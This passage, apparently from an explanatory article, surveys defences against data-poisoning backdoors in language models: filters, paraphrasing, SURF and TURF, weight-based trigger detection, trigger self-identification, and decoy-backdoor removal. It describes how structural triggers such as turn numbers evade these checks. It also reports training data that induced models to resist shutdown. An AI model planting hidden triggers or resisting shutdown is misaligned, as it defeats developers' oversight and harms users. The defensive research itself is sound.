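Paraphrasing removed almost a third of the effect in GPT-4.1 and almost half in GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and from the judge marginal, but that description is fair only for the judge. Paraphrasing was also unreliable, since in GPT-4.1 Mini the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24% while the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each rate is based on 50 questions, so some of this variation is chance. The classifier trained on real poison eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

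None of this shows that form carried the poison. Draganov and colleagues suspect that subtle patterns of wording and framing carried it, but they leave the question open. Their paraphrases changed words but often kept the length and layout. For example, one answer listed three party supplies as three short fragments, and its paraphrase listed the same three in the same order. A test of form would keep the wording as close as possible while changing the length and layout.

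Filters differ in how much form they can detect. The word-frequency filter mostly flagged tokens such as code-block markers, so it can detect some layouts, but it can't detect the order of turns because it only counts words. A judge can read a system prompt or notice a list, but it must also classify them as suspicious. Paraphrasing one answer at a time leaves the roles, the system prompt and the number of turns unchanged. If every second reply in the kitchenware shop's data is in German, paraphrasing those replies in German preserves the pattern. Translating users' messages into another language and back had just as little effect on the turn-number backdoor built by Lu and colleagues.

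### Predicting what a dataset will teach

An auditor can read a dataset and predict what a model will learn from it, rather than look for bad examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and language models do this. They automatically generated 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. The datasets look ordinary, but each induces one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

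In the study, 21 machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and picked the behaviour they expected from the list of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task. Many datasets induced several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that the dataset really caused:

| Who predicted | Any behaviour the dataset caused | The behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
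| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |

The last row follows from the finding that 67% of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. The stricter column is therefore more informative, and the model's lead over the researchers is larger there.

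A developer would face a harder task in one way, because the participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from only eight options. When another model had to name the side effect without a list, all four of its guesses were wrong for 19% of the full collection. But the participants' task was unusually hard in another way, because many of the datasets came from methods that favoured data that fooled automated auditors. Accidental side effects may therefore be easier to foresee.

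All the datasets consist of single questions and answers, and none was built around a structural trigger, so it is unknown whether a judge would predict a rule like "German, but only from the second reply". To notice it, the judge would have to compare positions across many records. A simple program can do this more reliably, by tabulating the language, length and refusal rate of replies by turn number, system prompt and layout. In the shop's data, the table would show German in none of the first replies and some of the second ones. This would catch only behaviours visible in the answers, so it would miss the lists of numbers that taught a model to speak German.

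### Searching for misplaced behaviour with SURF

After training, the developer can test the model itself. Murray and colleagues, who found the accidental links in Tülu 3, built a tool for this called SURF. The developer describes a failure in words, and SURF searches for the features of prompts that cause it, without needing access to the model's weights.

Suppose the shop's model answers in German whenever a message contains a numbered list. The developer doesn't know about the list but asks SURF to look for replies in the wrong language. SURF starts with a pool of prompt features, here only four, and picks from them at random. One language model writes a prompt with the chosen features, the shop's model answers it, and a judge scores the failure from 0 to 100:

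| Features of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Numbered list, refund | 90 |
| Numbered list, formal language | 80 |
| Refund, formal language | 10 |
| Kettle, refund | 0 |

SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts, in this case the top three. The weight of each feature is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of features in prompt *j* and $s_j$ is its score. The numbered list gets 90 + 80 = 170, the refund 90 + 10 = 100, formal language 80 + 10 = 90 and the kettle 0. Dividing by the total of 360 gives the chance of picking each feature in the next round. The list's chance rises from 25% to 47%, while the refund gets 28%, formal language 25% and the kettle 0%. More of the new prompts then contain lists. These prompts score high and replace weaker ones, so after a few rounds nearly every prompt that SURF keeps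 has a list in it.

The real tool, SURF, typically writes 360 prompts per round, each with up to five features, and runs about 15 separate searches. It found misplaced behaviour in all seven models that Murray and colleagues tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of attempts when the researchers rephrased the prompts. Because SURF selects the worst cases it can find, these rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

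SURF could find a layout trigger if its pool contains a feature that describes the layout. Suppose the pool has 10,000 features and every prompt uses five. The opening rounds of 15 searches contain 5,400 prompts, so any one feature has a 93% chance of appearing at least once, but a particular pair has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing together. SURF would therefore probably miss a trigger that needs both a numbered list and the word "refund", unless the list alone sometimes produced German and so led the search to try more prompts with lists.

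SURF would miss a trigger based on turn number, because it sends one message and scores one reply. A developer could extend it by treating the number of earlier exchanges as another feature. If every prompt needed nine replies, each round would take 3,240 replies instead of 360. The extended search might still miss a backdoor that combines form and content. Lu and colleagues trained a version of their backdoor that activates only from the ninth turn on and only when a particular word is present. When both conditions were met, it worked 95.6% to 98.7% of the time, depending on the model, and it almost never activated otherwise.

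### Tracing a behaviour back to the data with TURF

Once the developer has a bad reply, Murray and colleagues' other tool, TURF, looks for its source in the training data. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer, and TURF groups similar question descriptions together. TURF then identifies what is wrong with the reply, such as "provides extensive code", finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts how many belong to each group of questions. When Tülu 3 wrote code that nobody had asked for, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from questions written in formal, elaborate language, as the prompt was.

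This works well for accidental links, which often involve thousands of examples. The smallest group Murray and colleagues report tracing this way contained about 220 questions on the model's identity, which supplied 212 of the 1,000 matches. Ten poisoned conversations would probably supply about ten matches, and matches from common kinds of question could easily outnumber them. The descriptions also cover what a question and answer look like but not where they come in a conversation, so a developer who suspected a turn trigger would have to add the turn number.

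### Reading the trigger from the weights

A company that receives only a finished model can't trace the model's behavior to the training data, but it can compare its weights with those of the original. In the small models that Khilar trained to accept wrong capital cities after a short phrase, this comparison was enough to identify a word of the phrase without running the suspect model.

Fine-tuning changes the matrices that process each token. Khilar's method measures how strongly those changes act on every token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with the same measurement on clean fine-tuned models. Suppose the change acts on "the" with a strength of 40 and on "Michael" with a strength of 9. If clean models average 38 for "the" with a standard deviation of 4, its standard score is (40 − 38)/4 = 0.5. If they average 5 for "Michael" with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is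 (9 − 5)/0.5 = 8. "Michael" is therefore the better candidate, even though the change acts on it less strongly. The comparison is essential because even two unrelated clean models rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78.

The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. But the method failed in every case when an attacker who knew about it trained the model to keep the measurement low, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion parameters. An earlier detector that also used only weights separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did much worse at 7 billion.

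The method is of little use against structural triggers, because it outputs a single token of at least three letters. It discards punctuation and numbers, which make up many layouts. A turn-number trigger depends on how many role markers the conversation contains, and those markers appear in every conversation, so no particular word should stand out. A simpler test based on the same measurement, which only checks whether any token has an abnormal score, flagged every backdoor in Khilar's experiments. It has not been tried on a turn-number backdoor.

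### Questioning the model

An auditor can also ask a model about itself. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged a model with a planted preference for Reagan in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

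Models usually can't name their own triggers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained them to do it. They first trained each poisoned model on its own data in reverse, so that it saw an answer and had to produce the question. They then asked it to guess its trigger, added each guess to ten requests and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared. Reinforcement learning rewarded guesses that worked, with a bonus for short ones:

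$$R = \frac{E\,(1+\ell)}{2}$$

*E* is the share of requests on which the guess works, and *ℓ* falls from 1 for a one-token guess to about 0.5 for a 20-token guess. A guess that works on 90% of requests scores 0.90 if it is one token long and about 0.69 if it is 20 tokens long.

The researchers scored the final guesses by their overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. For all five backdoors, the scores rose from below 0.01 before reinforcement learning to between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The lowest score understates the result, because that model had produced a shorter version of its trigger that still worked. Training the models to behave normally when given the guessed triggers then cut the attack success rates from 54–100% to 0–5.1%. For two of the five backdoors, this also made the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

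The developer has to know what the backdoor does, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, and needs the training data for the reversed stage. The reward also works only if the trigger is a piece of text, such as a fixed heading or formatting instruction. If the shop's model correctly guessed "the ninth turn", the software would add those words to an opening message, the reply would be in English, and the guess would earn no reward. To find structural triggers, the software would have to build the conversation that the guess describes, in this case one with nine turns.

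### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training can sometimes remove a backdoor that the developer has never identified. Training on ordinary clean data is unreliable, since the turn-number backdoor mostly survived it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied another method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

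Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, working as an agent with tools such as email and file storage. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In 19 experiments, the old trigger survived but now set off the new behaviour. In 10, the old backdoor partly survived, and in 15 it remained fully active. These 44 cases match the reported 44% survival rate only if there were 100 experiments, but Huang and colleagues give the total as 115.

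Training away the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs where it learned to point out the known trigger and decline the planted instruction. Internal measurements of one cleaned model still showed traces of the original trigger, although the behaviour had gone.

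Hidden backdoors were harder to remove from models that had several. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training away one the developer already knew about also removed 52 of the other 60 backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a related method for developers who do their own training, who would mix a known backdoor into the original dataset and remove it afterwards.

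The triggers in Huang and colleagues' experiments were a location or network address in the system prompt, the language of the request, or a formal style. Language and style are close to form, because a user can make the same request in French or in bureaucratic English. The experiments did not test turn numbers, lengths or layouts as triggers. The original backdoor never remained fully active when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, so a developer who suspected a turn-number trigger might do best to plant and remove another turn-number trigger. This is untested, and the developer would have to guess the type correctly.

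### The missing test of varied form

A more direct defence would be to vary the form of the data during training, so that no layout, length or turn number predicts the planted behaviour. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues found template changes that break refusals, and they suggest training on many templates with different role markers, separators and system messages. They propose this as a defence against users who tamper with the template, and leave testing it to future work. No published study seems to have tested varied templates as a defence against poisoned data, and there may be none on varied turn counts and lengths either.

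Related results make the idea plausible. Hiding the template during safety training made refusals depend less on it, and varying the system prompts of clean examples made stratified inoculation more effective. But neither experiment tried to break a link that an attacker had planted.

The missing experiment could use the shop's harmless German backdoor. Researchers would make four poisoned datasets, each with a different trigger: a customer's name, a fixed system prompt, a long conversation or a particular turn number. They would train separate models on each dataset unchanged, with random templates, with random turn counts and with random lengths. Repeating each combination three times would take 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 training runs. Every run would need the same number of training steps and about the same number of German tokens in the loss, since both can change a poison's strength. The researchers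 would test each model on the original template, a template absent from training, near misses such as the turn before the trigger, and ordinary questions.

The result is hard to predict because varying the form could also help the attacker. The turn-number backdoor almost stopped working when Lu and colleagues rewrote conversations in an unfamiliar format. But a model that learned the same backdoor from many templates might count turns in any of them, and rewriting would then no longer help.

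Varying the number of turns has a similar problem. Suppose that every conversation in a dataset has nine turns and only the ninth reply is in German. The developer adds between zero and four harmless exchanges to the start of each conversation, using each number equally often. The German replies now fall anywhere from the ninth turn to the thirteenth, mixed with English replies that have also moved:

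| Turn | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies in German | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Although the ninth turn now predicts German poorly, the thirteenth has become a perfect predictor, unless the developer also has longer conversations with English replies. A developer who tested only up to the ninth turn would conclude that the defence had worked.
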